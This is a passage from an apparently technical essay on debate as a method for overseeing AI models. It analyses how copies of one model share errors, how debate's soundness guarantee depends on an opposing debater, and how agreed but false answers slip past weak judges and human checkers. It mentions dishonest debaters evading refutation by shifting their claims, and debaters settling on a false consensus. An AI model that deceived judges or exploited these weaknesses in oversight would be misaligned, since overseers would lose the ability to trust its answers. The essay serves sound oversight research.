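The rows come from different models and benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. For example, at the upper end of the one-family row, models from the same family appear to share more errors than copies of one model do, which can't really be true. Chen also counts two models as failing together even if their wrong answers differ. But the gap between the top row and all the others is large. Even debaters from different companies share more than twice as many errors as one would expect from unrelated models.

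With two debaters, their accuracies and the correlation between their errors determine how often both are wrong. Chen proves that with three or more, accuracies and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them are wrong, so that rate has to be counted directly. Chen ran 67 models on 330 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and found 17, or 5.2%, that every model got wrong. The pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty answer keys or grading mistakes would also affect the result. Chen had to regrade all the answers in an earlier part of the study because the first grading program had misread wordy models. Still, there seem to be some problems that every available model gets wrong, and on those it doesn't help to look for a partner that makes different errors.

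Chen also points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when all the answers are wrong. In the 1,000-question example, a perfect judge choosing between the two copies' answers would get at most 839 questions right.

The overlap between developers may be growing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Simply counting how often two models agree would have misled them, because accurate models agree a lot just by being right. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore built on an older measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

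similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Their version, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that lean 51% to 49% in opposite directions count as similar. For two copies of one model on two-answer questions, CAPA equals r.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, both overall and within individual subjects. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and its cause is unknown. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the study doesn't show whether the trend has continued.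 According to Chen's summary, an earlier study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues also found that errors were more correlated between more accurate models, and between models from the same provider.

One of Tan and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is five times as large, and the count requires both models to repeat the same wrong answer in every sample. Open-ended trivia also allows many wrong answers, whereas two models that both get a two-answer question wrong must give the same answer.

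The judge may also share the error. Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' free-text answers without a reference solution. The judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble capable judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A judge model that resembles the two debaters may therefore favor their shared error even before it reads their arguments.

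## What debate promises, and why it needs an opponent

On about 906 of the 1,000 example questions, two sincere copies defend the same answer, and on 161 of those the answer is false. The case for debate as a safety method takes for granted that somebody will attack a false answer. The oversight guarantee, the claim that debate leads the judge to accept true answers and reject false ones, rests on four premises:

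1. The judge can settle small disputes correctly.
2. A false answer contains a flaw that a debater could narrow down to a small dispute.
3. At least one debater can find that flaw.
4. That debater has a reason to expose it.

Irving and colleagues summarize most of this in the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

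### A false count of primes

Irving and colleagues use counting primes to show how debate narrows a large claim. In a small version of their example, the question is how many of the numbers from 1 to 16 are prime. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice mistakenly thinks 15 is prime and answers seven. The judge can add but has time to test only one number.

Alice has to split her count, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob has found only two from 9 to 16, so he disputes that count. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the second count. She then claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob disputes the Last pair, so Alice has to say which of its numbers is prime. She says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Because the parts must add up to the total, a false total means that the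 count for at least one part must also be false. Four splits are enough to narrow 16 numbers down to one, and 20 are enough for a million.

Most disputes don't end in a claim as easy to check as 3 × 5. Irving and colleagues also imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, and the judge checks whether the conclusion follows, without understanding many of the terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can check inferences this way reliably.

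### Completeness and soundness

The two halves of the guarantee are known in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, as completeness and soundness. A protocol is complete if a debater with a true answer can defend it, and sound if a debater can defeat a false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define both for a debate in which Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. They use two thresholds, c above one half and s below it.

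- Completeness: if the claim is true and Alice plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does.

Completeness is easy to achieve on its own, since a judge who accepts everything has it. Soundness catches errors, but it depends on Bob playing "honestly", which here means following a strategy that exposes the flaw. A Bob who sincerely believes the false claim doesn't qualify. Agreement between copies therefore leaves completeness intact but removes soundness, so nothing in the definition protects the judge from a false answer that both copies believe.

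The theorem in the 2018 paper shows how much work the opponent does. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fast algorithm H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". If Alice alone may submit a statement x, she wins when

∃x H(q, x) = 1,

that is, when some statement convinces the judge. This covers the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a filled-in sudoku. If Bob may answer with a statement y, Alice wins when

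∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

so she now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further exchange adds another such pair. If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play answers every question in PSPACE. This class contains everything that a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including the best move in a game of Go with a limit on turns.

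The symbol ∀y, "for every y", stands for Bob. It is accurate only if Bob finds a damaging reply whenever one exists, which is why the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. If Bob argues for the same answer as Alice, he picks a reply that helps her, and the condition becomes ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y) = 1. Two statements with the same purpose amount to one longer statement, so the second debater no longer lets debate solve harder problems, and debate covers NP at best. The judge may also accept falsehoods. If Bob agrees with Alice's false count of seven primes, he can steer the debate toward the numbers from 1 to 8, where the judge confirms that 7 is prime and accepts the wrong total.

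### When the opponent stays silent

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially many steps, more than any real model can carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a feasible number of steps. They treat a task as a computation of T steps, some of which call for a human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater needs roughly T × log T steps. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the task is, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

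People can judge the same case differently, so a second protocol works with probabilities. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises that figure. However, the result must not depend too heavily on single judgments. If a small shift in those judgments can move the final probability by up to K times as much, the number of human judgments needed grows with K².

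If Bob never objects, the judge accepts Alice's result without checking a single step. The same rule applies after training, when developers trust Alice's output as long as Bob points out no flaw. This is reasonable in the proof, which assumes that both debaters know accurately how a human would judge any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of the models, and ask whether approximate knowledge would be enough. If two copies share an error in this knowledge, both approve the bad step, Bob doesn't object, and the judge accepts a false answer without a human judging any step.

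Earlier experiments with people had a similar rule. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that OpenAI ran in 2019 about tricky physics problems, in which one participant defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The instructions told the judge that exactly one debater was trying to make true claims, and that nobody had an obvious good objection to a claim left unchallenged. Both statements make sense when the organisers have assigned the sides, but both are false when two copies sincerely share an error, and a judge who believed them would trust the wrong answer more.

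The same team introduced cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of its opponent that can't communicate. Dishonest debaters had kept evading refutation by changing what they claimed to have meant, which is harder when separate copies have to improvise the same story. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also build cross-examination into their proofs. Because it catches lies through contradictions between copies, it won't expose a mistake that all the copies share, such as believing that 15 is prime.

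### Knowing that there is a flaw without finding it

A debater can want to win and be certain that an answer is false, yet still be unable to show the judge that it is. Barnes and colleagues encountered this problem in arguments too large for either debater to understand. Researchers now call it the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with primes.

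Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can use a fast test to check that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. One of these claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. He has to guess an interval, almost certainly picks the wrong one, and loses to Alice.

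The 2025 protocol removes the need to locate the flaw. Alice, now the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error. Suppose a factor lies in one of ten intervals and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of Alice's ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01, so she earns almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

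The guarantee needs a measure of stability, ρ. If no subclaim is wrong with probability above ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε. Let d be the depth of the debate, the number of times it can split a claim. The theorem, which the researchers corrected in a version dated July 2026, then has two parts. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim of a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average earnings to

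(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin.

A prover facing that estimator can't gain much by answering falsely. Stability matters only for completeness, so an unstable argument may keep an honest prover from winning but doesn't help a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of published studies. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to undo the majority, so ρ is 4. Lease questions are far less stable. If nothing in a lease's 300 pages cancels page 12, an error about any one page reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 300.

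The theorem's proof builds the estimator out of the prover, as a somewhat larger computation that repeatedly calls the prover, so identical weights don't rule out an adequate opponent. But the construction corrects the estimator by repeatedly comparing it with the truth, and the researchers stress that nobody can run this procedure, because the truth is what the debate is meant to find. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training would still have to produce one.

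A sincere copy is not that estimator, because on a shared error it gives the false answer the same high probability as the prover does, and the prover collects nearly the full initial reward. Even a well-calibrated estimator might not single out the error. In the 1,000-question example, an estimator that couldn't tell which agreed answers are false might give each a probability of about 82%, their overall accuracy. That would lower the prover's average earnings by the right amount but treat true and false answers alike. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their result holds on average and doesn't promise a correct verdict on every question.

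These theorems are still far from applying to a deployed system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how developers might use debate to argue that a system is safe, and concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Can a judge manage with one debater?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that debate assumes two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and they try to do without the second model. This has long been possible for problems with an exact mathematical definition, because a weak checker can question a single powerful prover and catch a false claim. Those methods don't work when the task depends on human judgment, which nobody can write out as a formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had given this as the reason for using competing debaters.

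Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. The judge can then check a random sample of the judgments. If it takes errors in more than 5% of them to change the result, 60 random checks will miss all of those errors less than 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60 is 4.6%). The protocols also have to stop the prover from changing its record of the judgments partway through. Other structures can also work, but some structure is necessary, because other researchers have proved that no such method covers every task. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all.

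Spot checks don't depend on what the prover believes, so they catch honest mistakes as well as lies. But they are weak when the answer depends on one detail. A judge who reads 60 random pages of the 300-page lease has a 20% chance of seeing page 280. An opponent who knows about the schedule can send the judge straight to that page.

### No reason to object, and perhaps no ability

When two sincere copies share an error, neither has a reason to object to it, and training could make this worse. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out flaws because few are left, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Copies that agree on nine questions out of ten would get little practice at finding flaws.

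A protocol can give one copy a reason to disagree by assigning it the other side, but that doesn't make the copy able to find a mistake. Suppose Bob also takes 15 for a prime, and he is assigned to dispute Alice's count of seven. Each of her subtotals matches his own, so he has to guess which half to dispute at each step. He needs four correct guesses in a row to reach the mistake, and the probability of that is 1 in 16. With a million numbers and one mistake, the chance is about 1 in a million.

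Bob might respond to the order by testing every number again and discover that 15 is divisible by 3, which he could have done before the order. The copies could find the lease error the same way, since both can read page 280. But if the model has learned something false, and no passage or calculation available to it contradicts that belief, the assigned copy has a motive to object but no evidence to support an objection.

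Giving a model a different role seems to change its mistakes much more on some tasks than on others. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of an advocate, a skeptic and a domain expert that all ran on the same underlying model. On one dataset, the errors of the skeptic and the advocate had a correlation of 0.98, so the skeptic was almost always wrong when the advocate was. On another, the correlation was only 0.29. These personas were judging whether evidence supports a claim, though, and a skeptic who must argue a fixed side might search harder.

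### Young's formula for the value of a second debater

Young approaches the problem from what the debaters know. In his theory, each model's knowledge is a set of directions in a space of possible outputs, and the ideal answer is one more direction, of length 1. K is the length of the part of the ideal answer that the better model can cover alone. The other model's private knowledge, η, is the length of the part that only it can add. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the two models together reach a score of √(K² + η²). Debate therefore improves on the better model by

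Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

One of Young's cases has three directions. Both models have the first, only model A has the second, and only model B has the third. The ideal answer lies halfway between the second and the third. Each model alone covers 1/√2 of it, so K and η are both 0.707. Together they reach √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so debate adds 0.293.

If B's private knowledge shrinks to 0.1 while K stays the same, debate adds only √(0.51) − 0.707 = 0.007. With a seventh of the private knowledge, the gain is about a fortieth as large, because for small η it is roughly η²/(2K). If the two models share all their knowledge, η is zero and so is the gain. Young points out that identical weights make two debaters equally strong but also leave the second with nothing to contribute.

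### Testing the formula

Young's theory assumes that debate perfectly pools what the models know, so Δ is an upper limit. Young shows how pooling can fail when the models are rewarded for competing. If full cooperation scores 1 and cautious play scores 0.7, a bonus above 0.3 for playing strategically makes both models hold back.

Experiments also show that groups of models can fail to use knowledge their members have. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed discussions by hand. In 17, the right answer came up but the final selection step missed it, and in 65, the models reinforced each other's mistakes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared majority votes among three models before and after they debated. Debate improved the vote only slightly, and it consistently raised the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. Both results count against perfect pooling of knowledge,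 though neither involves a weak judge hearing opposed advocates.

The linear score is a bigger problem for questions like the lease. It gives partial credit for each piece of knowledge, so a model that has taken in 299 of 300 pages would score very well even if the missing page decides whether its answer is true. Young defends linearity mainly for small changes near a good answer and acknowledges that real standards have thresholds. With a threshold, a tiny difference between two copies, such as one of them having noticed page 280, can be worth far more than η²/(2K).

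Young also assumes a judge who scores every output perfectly. The formula compares one model with two under that judge, who doesn't need debate to tell true answers from false ones. It therefore leaves out how debate might help a weaker judge, like the one in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. Both debaters in that experiment saw the whole image and used the same search method, so neither had private knowledge and Δ would be zero. Yet the judge did far better after a debate than with random pixels, though a single honest helper might also have beaten random pixels. The results also depended on rules that Young's formula doesn't represent. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

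Later work with language models suggests that the judge matters too. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The relevant gap was between critic and judge, whereas η measures the gap between the two debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal turn raised accuracy with a deliberately weakened judge almost to the level that a normal judge achieved without it. In preliminary tests, the normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave some judges a false general belief about an unfamiliar subject, such as mirror life, before they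 heard a debate on a narrower point. As its title indicates, people corrected their judgments but weaker models did not, so even a well-informed opponent may not help some judges.

Young's result supports the conclusion that if no copy of a model could work out the true answer under any prompt or with any amount of searching, pooling the knowledge of two copies won't produce it.

Copies can still help a weak judge. A copy that knows 15 is 3 × 5 can tell the judge so, even if the other copy knows it too. Two copies may also use different knowledge when they answer, since one run may notice a passage that the other skips. Sincere debate can also fail between models that don't share weights. Two models from different companies may each know a great deal that the other doesn't, which makes η large, but if both believe the same false answer, neither is allowed to use that knowledge to argue against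 it.

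## Accepting the answer both copies believe

The simplest way to handle agreement is to trust it. A developer asks two copies of the model each question and accepts their answer if they agree. If they disagree, the copies debate and the judge picks a winner. Sincere debate more or less becomes this rule when the judge has no reason to doubt two debaters who argue for the same answer.

### How many answers the rule gets right

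Let j be the judge's accuracy on contested questions, and q, as before, the chance that one copy answers a given question correctly. The rule produces a true answer when both copies are right, and also when they disagree and the judge picks the right one:

accuracy = E[q²] + j × 2E[q(1 − q)].

In the 1,000-question example, the copies are both right on about 746 questions, both wrong on 161, and at odds on 94.

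| Judge's accuracy on contested questions | Right, out of 1,000 | Wrong | Shared errors among the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin flip) | 793 | 207 | 161 |
| 0.8 | 821 | 179 | 161 |
| 1 (perfect) | 839 | 161 | 161 |

If the judge flips a coin, the rule is exactly as accurate as a single copy, because setting j to one half turns the formula into E[q²] + E[q] − E[q²], which equals E[q]. A better judge adds (j − ½) times the contested share, so the gain is at most half of that share, or 4.7 percentage points here, with a perfect judge. The uniform model, whose copies disagree on 32% of questions, would rise from 80% to 89.6% accuracy with a judge who is right 80% of the time. The all-or-nothing model would stay at 80% with any judge.

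All 161 shared errors pass whoever the judge is. With the 80% judge they make up nine tenths of the errors that remain.

The value of j also varies between questions. About 14 of the contested questions involve a misconception that one copy happened to avoid. If the judge shares the misconception, it will probably side with the wrong copy. If the judge does worse than a coin flip overall, the rule is less accurate than asking one copy.

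### What happens when training rewards agreement

During training, a shared error does more damage, because the copies earn a reward for it every time it comes up. Suppose each copy gets a reward of 1 when the two agree. On a contested question, the winner of the debate gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A copy that gives the true answer then earns, on average,

q + (1 − q)j,

since the other copy agrees with probability q and otherwise the judge has to be persuaded. A copy that gives the false answer earns (1 − q) + q(1 − j). The difference between the two is q + j − 1, so training favors the truth only if q is greater than 1 − j.

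With a judge who is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 20%. The misconceptions, with a q of 5%, fall below it. Their true answers earn 0.81 and their false ones 0.96, so the model learns to give the false answer even more often, which widens the gap. The toss-ups are above the threshold, so the model learns to answer them correctly more often. If training ran to the end and each question moved separately, the model would get all the familiar questions and toss-ups right and all the misconceptions wrong. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 85%, but its copies would never disagree again, leaving the judge nothing to decide. Training would move the misconceptions toward the truth only if the judge were right more than 95% of the time.

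The closest experiments use majority votes instead of pairs of copies. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards every run that gave it. With two possible answers, this favors the truth when q is above one half, the same threshold as for the coin-flipping judge. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop that occurs when the most common answer is false. Training rewards the runs that gave it, so later runs give it more often and its majority grows. A much larger share of the harder questions had a false majority.

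Training a model on its own majority votes can ruin its accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model trained this way fell from 44.0% accuracy to 2.4%, while its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. By the end it answered nearly every question with the number 1, which was correct about 2.4% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar collapse on problems from a hard mathematics competition. Nearly all the voted answers were wrong throughout, the model grew steadily more consistent, and its accuracy ended at zero. Both models had under two billion parameters, and the competition problems were far too hard for the second, so these are close to the worst conditions for the method. Researchers still use it because it can improve a model when most of the majority answers are right.

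One remedy, used in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), is to withhold positive rewards unless one answer is well ahead of the rest. This protects against chance majorities on questions where the model is unsure. In the 1,000-question example, though, it would screen out the toss-ups but still reward the misconceptions, where 95% of copies give the same false answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such remedies treat wrong labels as a constant problem and ignore how they get worse during training.

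Changing the score for agreement has a larger effect. The zero-sum scoring of the 2018 proposal would treat an agreement as a draw and give each copy one half. The true answer would then earn j − ½ more than the false one, whatever q is. Leaving agreed questions out of training has much the same effect, because the model then learns only from debates. Either way, training favors the true answer wherever the judge does better than chance. This effect is weak on misconceptions, since two copies disagree on them only 9.5% of the time, and it disappears if no copy ever gives the true answer. It reverses if the judge shares the misconception. Still, a developer who wants to accept agreed answers in use does not need to reward them in training.

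### Debaters who may change their minds

On contested questions the rule's value depends on j, which can be low. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weak judge models 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. The debaters were different models (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking). Each argued for the answer it had given by itself, so the debate on these questions was sincere. The judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as tossing a coin between the two answers. If j were that low in the 1,000-question example, debating the contested questions would gain nothing over asking one copy.

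Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative in which the debaters work together. For up to five turns, each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points on which they conflict, assesses which model has the stronger case on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. The exchange stops early if the two agree, and the judge then gives a verdict. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, which beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset, judge and pair of models.

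That is a clear gain over debate, but a judge who followed the answers the stronger model of each pair gave alone would have done slightly better, averaging 64.6%. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 did better together (67.6%) than Kimi K2 did alone (64.9%), but GPT-4o and Claude did worse together (56.5%) than Claude did alone (64.4%). To follow the stronger model, a developer also has to know which one it is. When Jiang and colleagues rebalanced the questions so that each model was right about half the time, which removes the benefit of always following one model, the collaborative method averaged about 59%.

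The models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, almost always adopted the agreed answer. It did so in 363 of 365 cases for one pair and all 242 for the other, despite instructions to override any agreement it distrusted. Its accuracy figures imply about 229 wrong verdicts out of 619. Unresolved disagreements and overrides can account for at most 14 of these, so in at least 215 cases the judge adopted a false consensus, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". In each of these cases, one model had started with the true answer and given it up.

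Accepting the consensus was still sensible for this judge, which got only 11% to 25% of the questions right by itself. It also could not have relied on the models' stated confidence, because they were usually about as confident when they settled on a false answer as when they settled on a true one.

Jiang and colleagues present it as an advantage that the result barely depends on the judge, since the method then works with weak judges. It did help most with the weakest judges, but with stronger ones debate was better by about three percentage points. If the outcome doesn't depend on the judge, the judge also can't correct it, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement traps could lead people to rely too heavily on the models.

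The study left out every question on which the two models agreed from the start, so it doesn't measure how often such answers are false. One of its examples suggests how a judge could come to accept a false one. The question asks which intermediate result helps to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. GPT-4o answered 6, and so did the judge when it worked alone. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the debate, GPT-4o never produced an equation that worked, and the judge changed its answer. If both debaters had been copies of GPT-4o with the same belief, they would have agreed on 6, and the judge would have had no reason to question an answer it had also reached.

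The default rule should count agreement only if the copies reach it separately. If they talk first, they may come to share an error on a question they would otherwise have disputed, and the judge will not hear that disagreement.

### How much unanimity should count

If agreement between two copies is weak evidence, a developer might ask ten. Whether that helps depends on how the copies' errors arise. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimous evidence can even lower confidence when there is a small chance that a shared fault has affected every witness.

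The main example is a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 79% chance of guilt after one identification, 92% after two and 94% after three, but only 59% after ten. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all pick the suspect, even a guilty one, so ten matching identifications suggest that the line-up was biased.

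The same reasoning applies to copies of a model. If n copies all give the same answer to a two-answer question, the probability that it is true is

E[qⁿ] / (E[qⁿ] + E[(1 − q)ⁿ]).

The table compares three cases. In the first, the copies' errors are independent and each copy is 79.3% accurate. The second is the 1,000-question example. The third is the same example, except that copies never answer a misconception question correctly (q = 0 instead of 0.05).

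| Copies that agree | Independent errors | 1,000-question example | Misconceptions with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 83.6% | 81.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 87.2% | 80.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 90.3% | 76.9% |

In the example, the second copy multiplies the odds that the answer is true by only 1.2, compared with 3.8 if errors were independent. The odds keep rising slowly as more copies agree, because copies occasionally avoid a misconception, and they get familiar questions wrong even less often. In the last column, copies never avoid the misconceptions but still occasionally get familiar questions wrong (20 copies all get one right only 67% of the time). Perfect agreement among many copies is then slight evidence that the answer is wrong.

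Unanimity among the copies is a reason to doubt their answer only if the model is more consistent when it is wrong than when it is right. Strong models are probably very consistent in both cases, so their unanimity would be little evidence for or against the answer. Running more copies would use more compute without adding much evidence.

Gunn and colleagues also describe a limit on how far repetition can reduce error. A common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should bring the risk down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept everything. They put the chance of that at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, and more repetitions don't lower it. For copies of a model, the corresponding limit is the share of questions that every copy gets wrong.

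Gunn and colleagues recount a remedy of sorts from ancient Jewish law, which required a court of 23 judges to acquit a defendant they had unanimously condemned. That rule makes sense where acquittal is the safe default, but rejecting every unanimous answer would be a poor way to answer questions, since most agreed answers in the 1,000-question example are true. A developer's nearest equivalent is to treat an agreed answer as unproven and look for evidence from outside the model.

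### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

A person is the obvious source of outside evidence. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people oversee a model they know is usually right. In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question a GPT-3.5 model about them. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. People were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by copying the model's direct answers, which were right 75% of the time.

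Participants did resist some of the model's errors. The model was wrong 192 times, once for each participant, and in 72 of those cases the participant still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of the 72, however, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The accuracy figures also imply that participants ended up wrong on roughly 18% of the questions the model had right.

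In the second experiment, 106 people had about 20 minutes per question to research GPT-4's answer on the web, without other AI tools. The model was again right 75% of the time. Participants' final accuracy was 73% to 74%, and a separate group of ten who never saw the model's answer scored 73%. Searching the web made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right.

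Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published the second experiment as a conference paper, also titled *Confirmation Bias*. It quotes participants who had looked for evidence against a false answer and found none. One concluded, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." A careful person could easily make the same mistake in the lease example. She would find the clause on page 12 that the copies quoted and become more confident in their answer without having read page 280.

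Both experiments used old models and participants who weren't experts. No participant saw two copies agree, so neither experiment tested whether a second copy would make people more deferential, though that seems likely. Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those participants did best when they spoke to the model least. Part of their success may have come from answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works while people know things the model doesn't, but people who use it never catch a false answer on a subject where they have to defer.

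### Abstaining, referring and auditing

Instead of accepting every agreed answer, a developer can withhold agreed answers, refer them to a person, or have people audit a random sample. The next table applies these options to the 1,000-question example, assuming a judge who decides 80% of contested questions correctly. "Study participants" are people who correct false answers and replace true ones with false ones at the rates implied by the first experiment.

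| Treatment of agreed answers | Right | Wrong | No answer | Answers people must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 821 | 179 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain | 75 | 19 | 906 | 0 |
| Refer all to perfect checkers | 981 | 19 | 0 | 906 |
| Refer all to study participants | about 750 | about 250 | 0 | 906 |
| Audit 10%, with perfect checkers | 837 | 163 | 0 | 91 |

Abstaining removes all 161 shared errors, but it also discards 746 true answers. It might suit a decision where a mistake would be catastrophic and delay would do little harm, but it makes the model nearly useless for ordinary questions.

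Whether referral helps depends on the people who check the answers. If they correct a share s of false answers and spoil a share t of true ones, referral raises accuracy only if 161s is greater than 746t, so s has to be more than about 4.6 times t. The participants in the first experiment corrected about 38% and spoiled about 18%, so s was only about twice t, and referring every agreed answer to them would lower accuracy by about seven percentage points. Experts would probably do much better, but if they could check every answer, there would be little need for debate.

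Auditing 10% of the agreed answers corrects only about 16 errors, so the audit's main use is to estimate how many remain. If the auditors are always right, they would find about 18% of a random sample of 91 agreed answers to be false, give or take eight percentage points. The developer would then know that agreement on these questions is unreliable, which they couldn't learn from the copies.

Fallible auditors reject a share t + (s − t)e of the answers, where e is the true error rate. Auditors like the study participants would reject 18% if every agreed answer were true and 21% at the example's actual error rate. A sample of 91 is far too small to tell these apart. Auditors who share the model's misconceptions would reject none of the false answers that matter, and the developer would see an excellent result. An audit by people who can't check the answers therefore measures how often they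 disagree with the model.

Researchers can measure s and t by adding questions with known answers, including some that the copies agree on but get wrong. The estimates apply to the other questions only if the errors are about as hard to spot there, and errors that somebody has already found are likely to be easier to spot.

### The best case for the rule

Accepting agreed answers reduces the number of debates the judge has to follow from 1,000 to 94 in the 1,000-question example. Generating two direct answers per question takes little compute.

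More ambitious methods can do worse than this rule. The agreed answers are 82.3% accurate, so any procedure that reopens them has to be right more often than that to improve on them. If the copies debated every question from opposite sides and the judge was right 80% of the time, there would be 800 true answers, compared with 821 under the rule. The judges in the study by Jiang and colleagues were right about half the time after a debate, so having them judge a debate on every agreed answer would make those answers much less accurate.

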